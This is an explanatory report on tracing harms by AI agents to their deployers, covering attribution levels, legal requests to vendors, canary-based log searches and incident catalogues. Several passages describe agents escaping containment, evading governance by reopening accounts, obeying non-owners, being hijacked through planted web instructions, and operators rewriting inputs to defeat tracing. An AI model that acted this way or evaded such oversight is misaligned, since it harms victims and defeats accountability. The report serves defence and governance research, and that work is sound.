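# Harms from AI agents with no traceable deployer or responsible operator

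## What does it mean for an AI agent to have no traceable deployer?

An AI agent is a program in which an AI model chooses actions and carries them out through tools, such as a browser, an email account or a command line. Agents ordinarily act for a person or firm that starts them, gives them a task and pays for the computing they use. When an agent harms a stranger, the victim, the police or a court will want to know who deployed it. An agent has no traceable deployer if nobody can find this out. The term covers several quite different situations.

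In a hypothetical case, a dentist learns that forty of her patients have received emails falsely claiming that she faked her qualifications. An AI agent is writing the emails from a week-old account under a name she does not recognise. Patients who reply get fluent, tailored answers within seconds, at any hour.

The developer is the person or firm that built the AI system. There may be more than one. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) describes agents whose base model comes from one company, fine-tuning (further training for a particular use) from another, and data from a third. The model vendor is the firm that runs the model on its own servers and logs each call against a customer account. The deployer is whoever set the agent running. The operator is whoever can direct or stop it now, usually but not necessarily the deployer.

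Each of them could know something different about the e-mails. The developer knows how the system tends to behave, but may know nothing about this copy if it released the software as a free download. The vendor has the model's inputs and outputs, with times and a customer account, but no record that the output reached patients' inboxes. The deployer knows what task he set, which may have been a smear campaign or just a request for a refund on a crown that he left the system to handle unattended. The operator knows how to switch the system off. The dentist has the messages, the address and the times, and the mail provider has whatever details it collected at sign-up.

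In *Who Owns This Agent?*, Chocron, Gressel and colleagues (2026) call this split the observability gap. The victim's side can observe the act and the vendor can observe the account, but neither can link the two alone. They write that agents are not inherently more anonymous than humans, since agents use many of the same accounts and networks and leave many of the same traces, and that human attackers create the same difficulty. Their analysis does not extend to deployers who run a model on their own machines, because there is no vendor and so the vendor's half of the evidence does not exist.

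Researchers use different terms for the roles around an agent. Chocron and colleagues use "operator" for whoever builds the agent, deploys it and holds the account. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) uses "owner" for the human who first configures the agent and can change or revoke its permissions. Usually one person fits all of these descriptions. But a deployer can sell the agent, lose the password, die, or have a stranger hijack it. After that, finding the deployer is a separate task from finding someone who can stop the agent.

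### Four levels of attribution

Attribution means tracing a harm to the agent that caused it, then to an account, then to a named person or firm, and finally to a party that can be held accountable. A trace can stop at any of these levels.

The dentist first has to establish that an agent wrote the e-mails, and which agent. Speed and odd hours suggest a program but don't prove it, because a determined person using a chatbot could produce much the same text. If more e-mails arrive from a new address, she can't be sure that the same agent sent them. Leibo and colleagues point out that an agent can potentially copy itself and acquire new credentials, whereas people find it hard to change their biometrics and social ties.

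At the account level, there are at least two accounts to find, and the dentist already has one of them, the mail account. The account at the model vendor is much harder to find. Nothing in an e-mail shows which vendor ran the model, and a vendor that receives her complaint has no efficient way to pick out one session among the many that were running at the time. Still, finding an account is very useful even if the trace goes no further. The mail provider can close the mail account, and the vendor, as Chocron and colleagues note, can warn, throttle, suspend or terminate the customer behind the model calls. Both services are chokepoints, meaning services that a harmful activity needs and that somebody can cut off without knowing who is behind the activity. Hosting and payment services are also chokepoints.

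A false name, a stolen card or a shell company can hide who is behind an account. A real name that belongs to the wrong person is harder to notice. Shapira and colleagues gave agents email accounts and command-line access and had twenty researchers probe them for two weeks. Some agents followed instructions from "non-owners", people with no administrative authority over them. So even if the name on the dentist's suspect account were verified, someone else could have given the order.

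Knowing the owner's name may not help the dentist much. The owner may be dead, penniless, or living where no court will help her. He may also have a legal defence. Leibo and colleagues expect owners to argue that they neither controlled nor foresaw what their agent decided, and if that argument succeeds, the dentist has no remedy even though she knows who the owner is and where to find him.

Investigators do not have to climb these levels in order. A deployer who confesses supplies a name before anybody has found an account.

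The chosen level of attribution also affects the attribution rate, which is the share of a stated set of harms for which that level was reached within a stated time. The dentist's case counts as a success on its first day if the level is "a mail account", but may never count as one if the level is "a named person". Readers can therefore learn very little from a rate reported without its level, time limit or set of harms.

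### Hidden, out of reach, or gone

An agent may have a deployer who is hiding. The trail to the operator of such an anonymous agent typically ends somewhere between the account and the operator's name. The agent itself can be ordinary. Because a person maintains the concealment, it can fail if that person makes a mistake, gets scared, or falls out with a friend who knows.

A deployer may instead be known but beyond the reach of enforcement. Strictly speaking, such a deployer is traceable. Shipowners have long posed the same problem, as Leibo and colleagues observe, because they may be foreign nationals or operate through shell companies in a jurisdiction that won't cooperate.

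An agent may also have no operator left. Leibo and colleagues imagine an agent that earns enough to pay its own server costs and runs for years after its owner's death. The hosting company's billing records may still contain the deployer's name, so a trace could identify the deployer without finding anyone who can tell the agent to stop. In the strict sense, an orphaned agent is one that keeps running when nobody directs it and nobody who could stop it knows it is running. This category is narrow, because an agent is no longer orphaned once the hosting company has noticed the dead customer's program and is able to shut it down.

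Leibo and colleagues tend to treat hidden owners and absent owners together, as cases with no identifiable human sponsor. They expect such cases to become common, and they suggest letting courts sanction the agent itself. They base the forecast on argument and thought experiments, not on a count of cases. Grouping hidden and absent owners also obscures a practical difference, since more police work may well find a hidden owner but cannot help when there is no owner.

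Whether the deployer is well hidden or doesn't exist, the dentist's patients get the same e-mails and an investigation is likely to find nobody. Since people often hide behind accounts, a hidden deployer is the better first guess. A claim that nobody is behind an agent needs its own evidence, such as records of how the agent runs and who pays for it, or logs showing that instructions stopped arriving.

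### Who deserves blame, and who can be found

Philosophers have argued for two decades about a "responsibility gap" in AI, a term easily confused with everything described above. A responsibility gap is a harm for which nobody is rightly held responsible, even when all the facts are known.

The term comes from Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*. He starts from the ordinary rule that we hold the operator responsible for what a machine does if it works as its maker specified, and the maker responsible if it doesn't. The rule is fair because it assigns responsibility to whoever has control. By setting out what the machine will do, the operating manual passes control from the maker to the operator.

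Matthias argues that learning machines break the rule. He imagines a Mars vehicle that stores pictures of the terrain it has crossed, along with how hard each stretch was, and uses them to choose its own route. It falls into a hole. The operator gave no command that sent it there. The programmer can reply that the algorithm was suitable and correctly written, and that the vehicle chose its route based on experience it gathered after landing. In another example, a self-adjusting lift leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses a business meeting, which causes considerable financial damage. Matthias argues that in such cases "nobody has enough control over the machine's actions" to take responsibility for them, and that society has to deal with this gap in responsibility because it won't give up such machines.

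Everyone involved in these stories can be identified. The owner of the building, for example, knows who made the lift. Matthias does remark that a software agent acts outside its creator's "observation horizon", so the creator may hear of a fault only much later, but this doesn't affect whether other people know who the creator is.

Lauwaert and Oimann (2025), in *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies*, deny that lack of control creates a responsibility gap. For a person to be morally responsible, they require that the person helped cause the outcome, freely decided to do so, and knew or should have known what might follow. They do not require control over events once they are under way. For example, a driver with epilepsy knows the risk of a seizure, drives anyway, and injures a cyclist during one. The driver could not control the wheel at that moment but is still responsible,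 having knowingly taken the risk. They argue that the same is true of a commander who deploys an autonomous weapon or the owner of a self-driving car, who can foresee the kind of accident that might happen even though they cannot predict the particular one.

This seems right, but Lauwaert and Oimann acknowledge that a gap may remain if the consequences were truly unforeseeable. Someone who gives an agent an email account and tells it about a grievance against a dentist can foresee abusive email, but someone who asks it to compare the prices of dental crowns probably can't, or couldn't when agents were new. As the public learns more about how agents misbehave, fewer deployers will be able to say they were surprised, so on this view the gap should shrink over time.

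Kiener (2024), in *AI and Responsibility*, goes further and finds too much responsibility where Matthias finds too little. He means answerability, which is weaker than blame. A person who helped cause a harm, and had an obligation to guard against that type of harm, owes the victim an explanation even if he did nothing wrong. A blameless lorry driver who runs over a child owes the parents an explanation. After an accident with a self-driving car, the engineers, testers, safety consultants and user all owe one too. In practice, Kiener thinks, there are too many people to hold them all to account, and picking out a few would be arbitrary. If he is right, the developer of the agent that tormented the dentist may well owe her an explanation even if nobody finds the deployer.

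An enforcement gap, by contrast, is a harm for which somebody is responsible but is not found, or is found but not reached. Lauwaert and Oimann give the example of stepping in chewing gum when the person who dropped it deserves a telling-off but is long gone. They call this an epistemic problem, a matter of what we know, as opposed to the "ontological" claim that no responsible person exists. They distinguish both from the problem of many hands, in which so many people contributed that it is hard to say who is responsible for what. When the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* capsized in 1987, several people shared responsibility, including a crewman who had gone to sleep and left the doors open. An agent assembled from several firms' parts could also raise this problem.

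The dentist's case is an enforcement gap if a spiteful ex-patient deployed the agent against her and hid his identity. It might be a responsibility gap if a well-known firm deployed the agent with every reasonable precaution and nobody could have foreseen what it did. The distinction matters because a legislature can address a responsibility gap through strict liability, which requires deployers to compensate victims whether or not they were at fault. In an enforcement gap, victims can't collect that compensation unless someone finds the deployer.

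### Containment breach and escape

A containment breach occurs when an agent gets outside the technical limits set for it. Suppose a company was testing the dentist's agent on a machine with no internet access, and the agent found a way out and began writing to her patients. That would be a serious failure by the company, but it could be easy to govern, because the company has the logs, knows which agent did it, can switch it off, and has a registered office where the dentist's lawyer can send a letter. All four levels of attribution may be established within a day.

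An agent can also stay within its technical limits and still be untraceable. If a deployer gives an agent a mail account and tells it to ruin a dentist, the agent can do so without crossing any of those limits, and it may be impossible to find the deployer. Whether an agent has left its limits is therefore a separate question from whether anybody can trace it.

An AI agent escapes ordinary governance when its harm continues because its own conduct defeats the means by which societies control other technologies. A breach or a failed trace is not enough. Those means include finding the culprit, but they also include chokepoints, which work even if the deployer is never identified. If the mail provider closes the account and the e-mails stop, the agent has not escaped governance, although the dentist may never learn who was behind the e-mails.

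The words "the agent's own conduct" distinguish what an agent does unprompted from what a person uses it to do. Suppose that the e-mails resume from a new account each time a provider closes the old one. If a hidden deployer keeps opening the accounts, or told the agent to, then a person is using a new tool to evade the law. If the agent opens them unprompted, and continues after its deployer has tried to stop it, the evasion is the agent's own conduct. The dentist could not tell the two cases apart without a record of what the deployer asked for.

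## How is an agent's action traced to a person, and where does the trail break?

Suppose the dentist goes to the police, and the agent runs on a rented server and calls a vendor's model over the internet. The investigator has to work backwards through several companies' records, most of which show little more than whom to ask next.

The first records are the dentist's own, so nobody has to be compelled to hand them over. Besides the address and the time, each e-mail carries technical headers that identify the mail service it came through. If an agent had broken into a firm's computers, the firm would instead check its server logs, which contain the network address behind each request.

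The mail provider has the account's sign-up details and the network addresses used to log in. American police can usually get subscriber details with a subpoena, a written demand that generally needs no judge's approval in advance. To read stored messages, they need a warrant, which a judge grants only on evidence of a crime. The dentist could also sue the unknown sender and ask the court for a subpoena, at her own expense.

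Public registries list the company responsible for each network address. Here it is a hosting firm, which has a customer name, a payment method and the rented server. Police with a warrant can copy the server's disk. If they find the agent's program, they will probably also find its API key, a secret string that the program sends with each request so that the model vendor knows which customer to bill. The key identifies both the vendor and the account, so the investigator can skip the hardest part of the trace. But there may be no disk to copy, because the address may belong to a service that relays traffic for thousands of people, or the customer may have given up the server weeks ago.

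The model vendor has a customer record and, if it still keeps them, the inputs and outputs of each call. OpenAI classes a user's name, email address, payment information and transaction history as "non-content" data, as opposed to the text that goes in and out of the model. The firm that built the model may not have the logs. According to Anthropic's *API and data retention*, Amazon holds the data of customers who use Claude through its Bedrock service, so an investigator would need to ask Amazon for it, not Anthropic.

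The last step is the payment record, which police can get from a bank or card company with a subpoena or court order. This is often the first point in the trail where anyone has checked an identity document, because banks, unlike most email providers, generally have to.

Chocron and colleagues accept that investigators can follow a chain like this for a single incident, but they worry about how many incidents there will be.

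### Asking the vendor for a name

Under its policy for government requests, OpenAI (2026) requires American authorities to produce a subpoena, court order or warrant for account details, and a warrant or its equivalent for prompts and replies. It makes an exception for emergencies involving a danger of death or serious injury. The request must also contain enough information to "unambiguously identify the user account(s) at issue". The dentist's investigator would struggle to meet this requirement, because they are trying to find out which account it was.

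Private victims have a harder time getting user data. OpenAI (2026) accepts civil demands for it only through California courts or, for users in most of Europe, through service on its Irish company. It warns that it may be unable to find an account from a name, a network address, a street address or a phone number alone. So even if the dentist had correctly guessed which ex-patient was behind the e-mails, the ex-patient's name might not have been enough for OpenAI to find the account.

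State officials can issue subpoenas. In August 2026 the Office of the Alabama Attorney General (2026) served OpenAI with one that listed a July 2026 intrusion among its defined terms.

Investigators can sometimes use the text of a chat, instead of an account name, to request a user's data. *Eight (or so) Questions to Ask about the ChatGPT Warrant* (Pfefferkorn, 2025) describes the first known US federal warrant for OpenAI user data. An undercover Homeland Security agent had been chatting with the administrator of several child-abuse sites, who described his use of ChatGPT and shared prompts and replies. The warrant covered whichever account had entered one specific prompt and received two specific, lengthy replies. OpenAI apparently provided a spreadsheet of data, whose contents are not public. The government has arrested a suspect, but Pfefferkorn does not attribute his identification to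 the spreadsheet. This case involved a man using a chatbot, but the same method would work on an AI agent's logs.

American law has not quite settled whether police always need a warrant for this. *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models* (Pfefferkorn, 2026) argues that they do under the Stored Communications Act, the federal statute on when providers hand over customers' communications. Courts have long treated the words a user types into a search engine as the contents of a communication, and Pfefferkorn sees no reason to treat a chatbot prompt differently. The ChatGPT warrant cited the same statute, though she acknowledges that the officer may have pasted in standard wording. Vendors' rules also differ. xAI, the maker of the Grok chatbot, asks for "appropriate legal process" and gives a subpoena as one example.

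Such requests are still rare but growing fast. In the second half of 2025, OpenAI received 224 government requests for non-content data and disclosed some data in 146 of them. It also received 75 requests for content and disclosed some data in 62. In the following six months, non-content requests rose to 620 and content requests to 146, according to OpenAI's *Trust & transparency*. Anthropic received 22 requests for user data in the second half of 2025 and provided data in nine. These counts cover every kind of investigation, and an account record may contain a false name, so they don't measure how often an agent's action is traced to a person.

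### Marking what the agent reads

If the investigator never finds an API key, he is left with a gap between what the victim can see and what the vendor can see. Chocron and colleagues give the example of the 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, where the victim and OpenAI each investigated their own half of the incident until the two inquiries connected.

The proposed remedy is to put something recognisable into what the agent reads. Suppose the police reply to one of the e-mails from a patient's address and mention an invented invoice number. The agent passes the reply to its model to answer it, and the model vendor's log records the number next to a customer account. The police note when the agent read the message and send the number and a narrow time window to every vendor taking part, since they don't know which one to ask. Each vendor searches only the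 sessions (connected runs of model calls, such as a conversation) active in that window and gets a ranked list of matches. It can then warn or suspend a customer itself, or return the matches to the police for further investigation.

Chocron and colleagues call the planted content a canary. The "authority" that plants it could be a police force, a platform's abuse team or an infrastructure provider. The vendor runs the search internally, so the authority doesn't see unrelated customers' conversations.

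Under the paper's definition, an exact-match canary can be any sufficiently long text that the agent read and that is unique within the window, so the police might not have to plant one. A reply that a patient had already sent to the agent could serve, as long as the vendor still has the log.

An agent that makes contact only when it chooses is harder to mark. The authority has to guess where the agent will go next, such as which employee it will write to or which computer it will probe, and leave marked content there. A wrong guess produces no evidence, but it doesn't incriminate anybody. The authority cannot mark an agent that sends messages and never reads anything from outside.

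Exact text can also change before it reaches the model. A phone agent's speech recognition may mishear a code, a browsing agent may summarise a page, and a hostile operator may reword everything that comes in. For these cases, Chocron and colleagues use "semantic" canaries, properties such as the writer's mood, the subject, the tone or the layout of a page. A classifier, a program trained to recognise such properties, looks for them in the logs. These canaries should survive rewording because the agent needs much of this information to do its job.

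One such property is not enough to identify anyone, because many people write angry e-mails. The authority therefore picks *k* properties at random from a list of *n*, works them all into what the agent reads, and keeps the selection secret. The vendor declares a match if it finds at least *m* of the *k* properties in a session.

For example, suppose the police plant five properties from a list of thirty and the vendor requires three, so *k* = 5 and *m* = 3. Suppose also that each property turns up by chance in one ordinary conversation in ten, independently of the others. The probability that an ordinary conversation contains at least three of the five is

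10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.009,

or a little under 1%. If a single property were enough, 41% of ordinary conversations would match. Now suppose the classifier recognises each planted property nine times out of ten. It will find at least three of them in the agent's session 99% of the time. If the vendor insisted on all five, it would succeed only 59% of the time. The choice of *m* is thus a trade between missing the agent and accusing other people.

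The secret draw matters because a hostile operator may know the list of thirty properties. He doesn't know which five the police chose, and there are 142,506 possible combinations.

### How well the search worked

Chocron and colleagues tested the method in three settings. For conversations, they generated 200,000 twelve-turn chats with a language model and used a list of thirty writing patterns. For web browsing, they marked pages from Common Crawl, a public web archive. For hacking, they built an agent that attacked fifteen practice websites, each containing a secret string for it to find.

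Exact codes worked almost perfectly when the operator wasn't trying to hide. The search recovered every code placed in a conversation or a practice site's responses. Codes didn't always survive the agent's ordinary processing of a page, but when a language model first extracted the text from web pages, the most durable visible codes still got through more than 60% of the time.

The results for semantic canaries, with five properties planted each time, were as follows.

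| Setting | Properties required | Marked inputs found | Found after general rewording | Found after targeted rewriting | Unmarked inputs wrongly matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 3 of 5 | 96.4% | 83.1% | 19.2% | 1.5% |
| Web pages | 4 of 5 | 96.9% | 96.2% | 93.9% | 10.6% |
| Hacking exercises | 4 of 5 | 96.4% | 92.9% | 71.4% | 3.6% |

In "targeted rewriting", the operator knows the whole list of candidate properties and alters any he finds. This nearly defeated the search in conversations, which are short and show each property in few places. Planting more properties helped, and with nine the search still found 84.7% of conversations after targeted rewriting. The rewriting was less effective against web pages because they repeat their purpose in headings, menus and body text.

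Some of these figures are less reliable than they look. The marked web pages and hacking sessions were longer than the unmarked ones, and Chocron and colleagues did not compare the two at equal length, so the extra text may partly explain why the classifier scored well. The false-match rate for hacking comes from only 150 unmarked sessions, so a single mistake moves it by about 0.7 percentage points. None of the tests used a vendor's live logs.

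The false-match rates are the bigger difficulty, because they apply to every session in the window. If ten thousand sessions were active when the agent read the marked reply, a rate of 1.5% would produce about 150 false matches alongside the one true match, and the web rate would produce over a thousand. A stricter setting, with nine properties planted in a conversation and six required for a match, lowered the false-match rate to 0.2%, or twenty sessions in ten thousand, but found only 79% of marked conversations.

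A human reviewer could dismiss most of the false matches in the dentist's case, since few other customers' agents will be writing about her qualifications. The police could also repeat the exercise with a fresh draw and keep only the accounts that match both times. How much that would shorten the list depends on whether the same innocent sessions keep matching. Either way, the result is only a lead, and Chocron and colleagues want the vendor's abuse-response or legal process to review a match before anyone acts on it.

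American courts may be uneasy about the search if police request it. In June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled in *Chatrie v. United States* that police had conducted a search when they obtained phone-location records from Google to identify who had been near a robbed credit union. It left lower courts to decide whether the warrant was adequate. According to NC Criminal Law's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026), the ruling may affect other warrants that look for an unknown suspect in a large database. A search for one unique invoice number resembles the ChatGPT warrant, which Pfefferkorn considered properly narrow, but a search for angry, talkative people that returns 150 accounts looks much more like the dragnets she objects to.

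Hiding from the search also makes an agent less useful to its operator. In separate runs with six planted properties, targeted rewriting cut the share of hacking exercises that the agent solved from 39% to 17%. An operator who knows the list and the threshold could instead discard everything that might be marked, but at the strict setting for conversations, this would also discard 84% of the unmarked ones. That would ruin a scam that depends on talking to its victims, but it would matter much less to an operator who can ignore most of the replies they get.

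### Where the trail breaks

An operator who runs the model on a machine he controls leaves no vendor log to search. The trace may still reach another account, such as the mail account the dentist already has or, if the machine is rented, the operator's account with the hosting firm. If neither identifies him, she knows at most that an agent did it. Chocron and colleagues expect that even malicious operators will mostly use vendors, because vendors' models are more capable and easier to set up, and they cite recent incidents as evidence. This is plausible, but part of that evidence comes from vendors' own reports, which mostly describe abuse that passed through a vendor and are less likely to include operators who avoid vendors.

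When someone uses a stolen account to run an agent, the trace leads to the account's owner instead of the person responsible. The vendor can still cut off access by closing the account or cancelling the stolen key, and login addresses and a sudden change in usage may show that someone else was using the account. A trace can also lead to the wrong person when an agent is hijacked. Chocron and colleagues describe a browsing agent that reads an instruction planted on a web page and starts sending data to an attacker. The account belongs to the deployer, but the attacker caused the harm and isn't named in the account record.

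A false identity can also hide the operator's name even when investigators have found the right account. They then depend on whatever the operator could not easily fake, usually the payment or a careless login from home. Participants in a closed workshop warned of a "traceability crisis" because login and logging systems assume that an identifiable human is behind each action, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's summary, *Autonomous Agents, Human Consequences* (2025). That assumption was unreliable long before agents; spammers, for example, were already hard to identify. Agents put more programs and firms between the person and the act.

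Once its logs expire, a vendor can no longer tell which customer ran the agent, even if it still knows all its customers and has their payment details. By default, OpenAI keeps the logs it uses to monitor abuse of its programming interface for up to 30 days, unless the law or a need to prevent harm requires longer. Anthropic's published rules are less clear. *How long do you store my organization's data?* gives a general limit of 30 days for inputs and outputs. Anthropic's technical documentation, as of November 2026, says that conversation content is not retained by default, except for its most capable models, which require 30 days. Both Anthropic sources allow up to two years for content flagged by its automated safety systems, so an agent may be traceable for much longer if its messages look abusive.

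Thirty days of logs can be too few for an investigation. *M-Trends 2026* (2026), from the security firm Mandiant, reports a median of 14 days between an intruder's arrival and the victim's discovery of it, up from 11. Suppose an investigator then needs ten days to get an answer from a mail provider and another ten to get one from a hosting firm. The investigator reaches the model vendor on day 34. By then the vendor has deleted the logs of the first four days, which may include the break-in itself, and it deletes another day's logs every day.

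Police can ask AI companies to preserve a user's data. OpenAI will do so for 90 days on a valid request and extend that once by another 90. But Anthropic describes these requests as covering data "associated with an account", which is a problem for an investigator who hasn't found the account yet.

OpenAI and Anthropic offer some customers "zero data retention", under which they generally do not store prompts and replies. OpenAI has a version with automated safety monitoring that requires storage under the customer's control, so the party under investigation may hold the records. These arrangements need the vendor's approval, which an unknown customer with a new account is unlikely to get, but someone who steals an approved company's key could still benefit from them. Commercial customers are pushing for more of this privacy. *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable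 5.1* (Willing, 2026) reported in September that Anthropic was backing away from mandatory retention for its top models after businesses complained, although Anthropic's November documentation still required 30 days' retention for those models unless the company expressly authorised an exception.

Borders can break the trace at two levels. If the record is abroad and the firm or its government won't cooperate, the investigator can't get the person's name and perhaps can't identify the account either. If the record is available but the person is abroad, the investigator may have a name but no way to hold that person accountable. PC Gamer's *OpenAI says it busted a shadowy Chinese operation* (2026) describes a trace that reached accounts and a probable country. Without needing a name or China's help, OpenAI banned a cluster of ChatGPT accounts that it said "likely originated in China" and had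 produced posts for a covert influence campaign.

Foreign police who want data from OpenAI's American company can sometimes get it directly, but otherwise they must go through treaties or other government channels. Cross-border requests have become easier within the European Union. Since 18 August 2026, according to CADE Project's *EU e-Evidence Regulation introduces new cross-border access rules*, judicial authorities in one member state can send orders straight to a provider's representative in another. The provider normally has ten days to hand over the data, or eight hours in an emergency. it-daily's *Data Disclosure* lists hosting companies and domain registrars among the firms covered, along with mail and cloud providers, and says authorities can have data frozen for an initial 60 days. Orrick's *New EU Rules on Cross-Border Access to Electronic Evidence* (2026) notes that traffic and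 content data, which are more revealing, need stronger judicial involvement than subscriber details. Denmark is outside the scheme, and Houthoff's *The EU e-Evidence Regulation enters into force* (2026) found significant gaps in implementation in the Netherlands and many other member states when the rules took effect. Faster orders help only if the provider has a representative within reach and still has the data, and they don't help when the server is in a country that ignores them.

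## How often can AI-caused harms be attributed to a person or firm?

No published study appears to have followed a set of harms by AI agents to see how often a trace like the dentist's finds the person or firm behind them. The nearest evidence is in catalogues of AI incidents that researchers and volunteers compiled for other purposes. Some have a field for the deployer's name, which at least shows which kinds of harm tend to have no named deployer.

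### Incidents with no name attached

The AI Incident Database is a public collection of reported harms involving AI. Members of the public and the database's editors submit press articles about an incident and name its alleged developer and deployer. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) analysed all 962 incidents in the database as of March 2025. Neither the developer nor the deployer was known in 9.4% of them, or about 90, and only one was known in about 19%. Both were known in 71.5%, and in almost 45% of all incidents they were the same organisation.

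About 80% of the incidents in which nobody was identified as responsible involved deepfakes, which are AI-made images, recordings or videos that imitate real people. In most of these, somebody shared the fake anonymously on social media. Others were scams, such as a cloned voice asking parents for money. Mostly, a person caused the harm using an image or voice generator and was hard to find because they posted under a false name or called from an unknown number, so these incidents provide little evidence about agents.

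*Alleged Developers*, a page of the MIT AI Risk Initiative's AI Incident Tracker, uses the same database but puts the share of incidents with an unknown developer much higher, at "almost a half".

The figures differ partly because they count different things. The 9.4% includes only incidents in which both parties were unknown, whereas the tracker's figure includes any incident with an unknown developer, such as one in which a well-known bank used a chatbot from a supplier that no article named. But this can't fully explain the difference, because even if the developer was the missing party in every incident with only one known party, the share with an unknown developer in Richards and colleagues' data would be only 28.5%.

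The rest probably comes from different versions of the database and different ways of reading its labels. The AI Incident Database's *Unknown actor* page includes a case in which a fake photograph of a burning truck brought four fire engines to a street in Manila. The entry lists the deployer as "Unknown actor" and the developer as "Image generation technology developers". Nobody knows which firm's generator made the picture, but the developer field isn't blank and doesn't contain the word "unknown". Richards and colleagues used the database's own fields after some cleaning, which included counting entries such as "unknown-hacker" as unknown. The MIT team has a language model process the reports and then spot-checks the results, so the two groups could easily have counted the Manila entry differently.

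A newer edition, the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?*, covers 1,600 incidents but no longer gives a share for unknown developers in its text. According to the paper, nobody has yet validated the classifications systematically. "Almost a half" is therefore an old figure from an unvalidated method, and it measures how often the developer was unknown, not the share of AI harms that go untraced.

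### A named developer is not a named deployer

Knowing which company trained the model behind the emails helps the dentist little if thousands of customers use that model. The deployer's name matters more to her. In Richards and colleagues' data, the share of incidents with a known deployer must be between 71.5%, where both the developer and deployer were known, and 90.6%, where at least one was.

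Even this range depends on what "deployer" means. In the database's guide for editors, the term covers organisations or individuals responsible for a system in use. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) describes the same field as the organisation operating the system, which does not obviously include private individuals.

Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, found a database entry that listed hackers as deployers alongside Meta, whose AI system they had exploited. Rather than rely on such labels, they gathered 9,001 incidents from three public databases and had a language model identify the provider and deployer of each from the underlying articles. They used the definitions in the EU's AI Act, under which someone who uses an AI system privately isn't a deployer. The dentist's ex-patient might therefore never appear as an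 unknown deployer, even if he hid his identity.

Deployers were also harder to identify than providers. When a second language model repeated the work on a sample, the two models' agreement was 0.86–0.92 for providers but 0.66–0.84 for deployers, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Some apparent failures to identify a deployer may therefore be disagreements about who counts as one.

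The study examined whether companies warn investors about the harms their AI causes, and its main results don't include the share of incidents with no known party. Of the 9,001 incidents, 6,771 involved no company registered with the US securities regulator. That count includes every incident involving only private companies, so it doesn't measure how many incidents had no known party. One private company, OpenAI, accounted for more incidents than any registered company except Alphabet.

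### Does a name bring an answer?

The highest level of attribution is a party that can be made to answer for the harm. Richards and colleagues conclude that having identifiable parties did not bring more accountability. They examined 48 incidents that the database's editors had tagged with at least one "response", a label meant for official statements by whoever developed or deployed the system. Incidents in which one organisation both developed and deployed the system made up 45% of the database but 33% of those with a response. Incidents with no known developer or deployer made up 9.4% of the database and 29% of those with a response.

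Public outcry is more common when nobody knows who caused the harm, and Richards and colleagues think a lack of other remedies helped to cause it. Only five of the 163 tagged reports were official, proactive responses from a developer or deployer, so the data don't show that anonymous culprits answer for their harms more often than known companies do. Most of the other reports recorded what victims, parents, schools, police and legislators did. For instance, after pupils at a New Jersey high school circulated fake nude images of their classmates, the reports covered parents' meetings and proposed laws.

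The evidence supports a more modest version of the claim. Companies whose names are known often say nothing useful in public, and the five official responses promised improvement without explaining what the company had learned. But a company may also pay a settlement or quietly fix its product, and editors might not tag that as a response. The name fields and response tags therefore cannot show how often victims got a remedy.

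Companies also rarely report AI incidents to investors. Allmendinger and colleagues found that companies reported 33 of 1,901 incidents (1.7%) in their own securities filings. All 1,901 incidents had an identified company, because the study design required one whose filings could be checked.

### What the catalogues of agent incidents record

Several newer catalogues deal with agents specifically. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) contains 487 records of events disclosed from 2022 to early September 2026. Of these, 285 are security flaws or demonstrations that researchers published, and only five involved real harm. Another 110 are attacks or attempts "in the wild", 92 of them harmful. The remaining 92 records are safety failures without an attacker, and 87 of these did harm.

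This makes 184 records with a real consequence for somebody. In 124 of them the agent acted, and in the other 60 it was attacked or a person acted on its output. Those 124 would be a reasonable starting point for an attribution rate, but the registry doesn't record whether anybody identified the deployer. Each record does include details such as the vendor, the target, how freely the agent could act, and what triggered the event.

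Adding the field might not help much, because public reports often omit details. In 390 of the 487 records, the sources don't establish how the agent's safeguards performed. The registry's admission rules also exclude many of the cases most likely to lack a named person or firm. Kumar and colleagues exclude deepfakes and require a source with a quotation that establishes the event. They set aside 52 leads that didn't meet this standard. The standard suits a registry of well-documented failures, but a harm that nobody can trace is likely to be less well documented.

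*Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026) catalogues agent incidents for ROGUE-AI, the paper's system for rebuilding reported incidents as experiments. The catalogue contains 199 suitable incidents selected from 253 reports, and 72 of them caused harm outside tests and demonstrations. An attacker was involved in only ten of the 72. In the other 62, the agent was doing roughly what its task required and ran into an ordinary hazard, such as a test database that was also the live one.

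The most common harm was data loss, which occurred in 32 of the 72 incidents. The paper's examples include a company's production database, a family's photographs and more than 200 of a user's emails. In such cases, the person who started the agent is often the victim or lives with the victim, so the harm is easy to attribute.

Neither catalogue reports how often the deployer was the victim. The 32 cases of data loss can't stand in for that count, because an agent can delete a stranger's files, and it can harm its deployer without deleting anything, for example by sending away the deployer's money. The ROGUE-AI labels also don't show whether anyone identified the deployer. They cover the setting, the root cause, the kind of harm, whether there was an adversary, whether an agent's decision caused the harm, and whether reproducing it would require training a model.

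Wang and colleagues also left out incidents in which an agent did what a malicious owner wanted, because they were studying agents' mistakes. But malicious owners have the strongest reason to hide. The catalogue would exclude the dentist's case, for example, if a spiteful ex-patient had ordered the emails. So even if the catalogue identified every deployer, it wouldn't show how often harms ordered by malicious owners can be traced to them.

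*Deviant Machines* (Lemieux and Abouzeid, 2026) codes a smaller collection of 18 incidents made public between February and September 2026. It uses "attribution" differently, to mean confidence that an autonomous agent performed the actions, which is roughly the lowest of the four levels used here. It groups the incidents into 16 rows and rates this confidence as high in 13.

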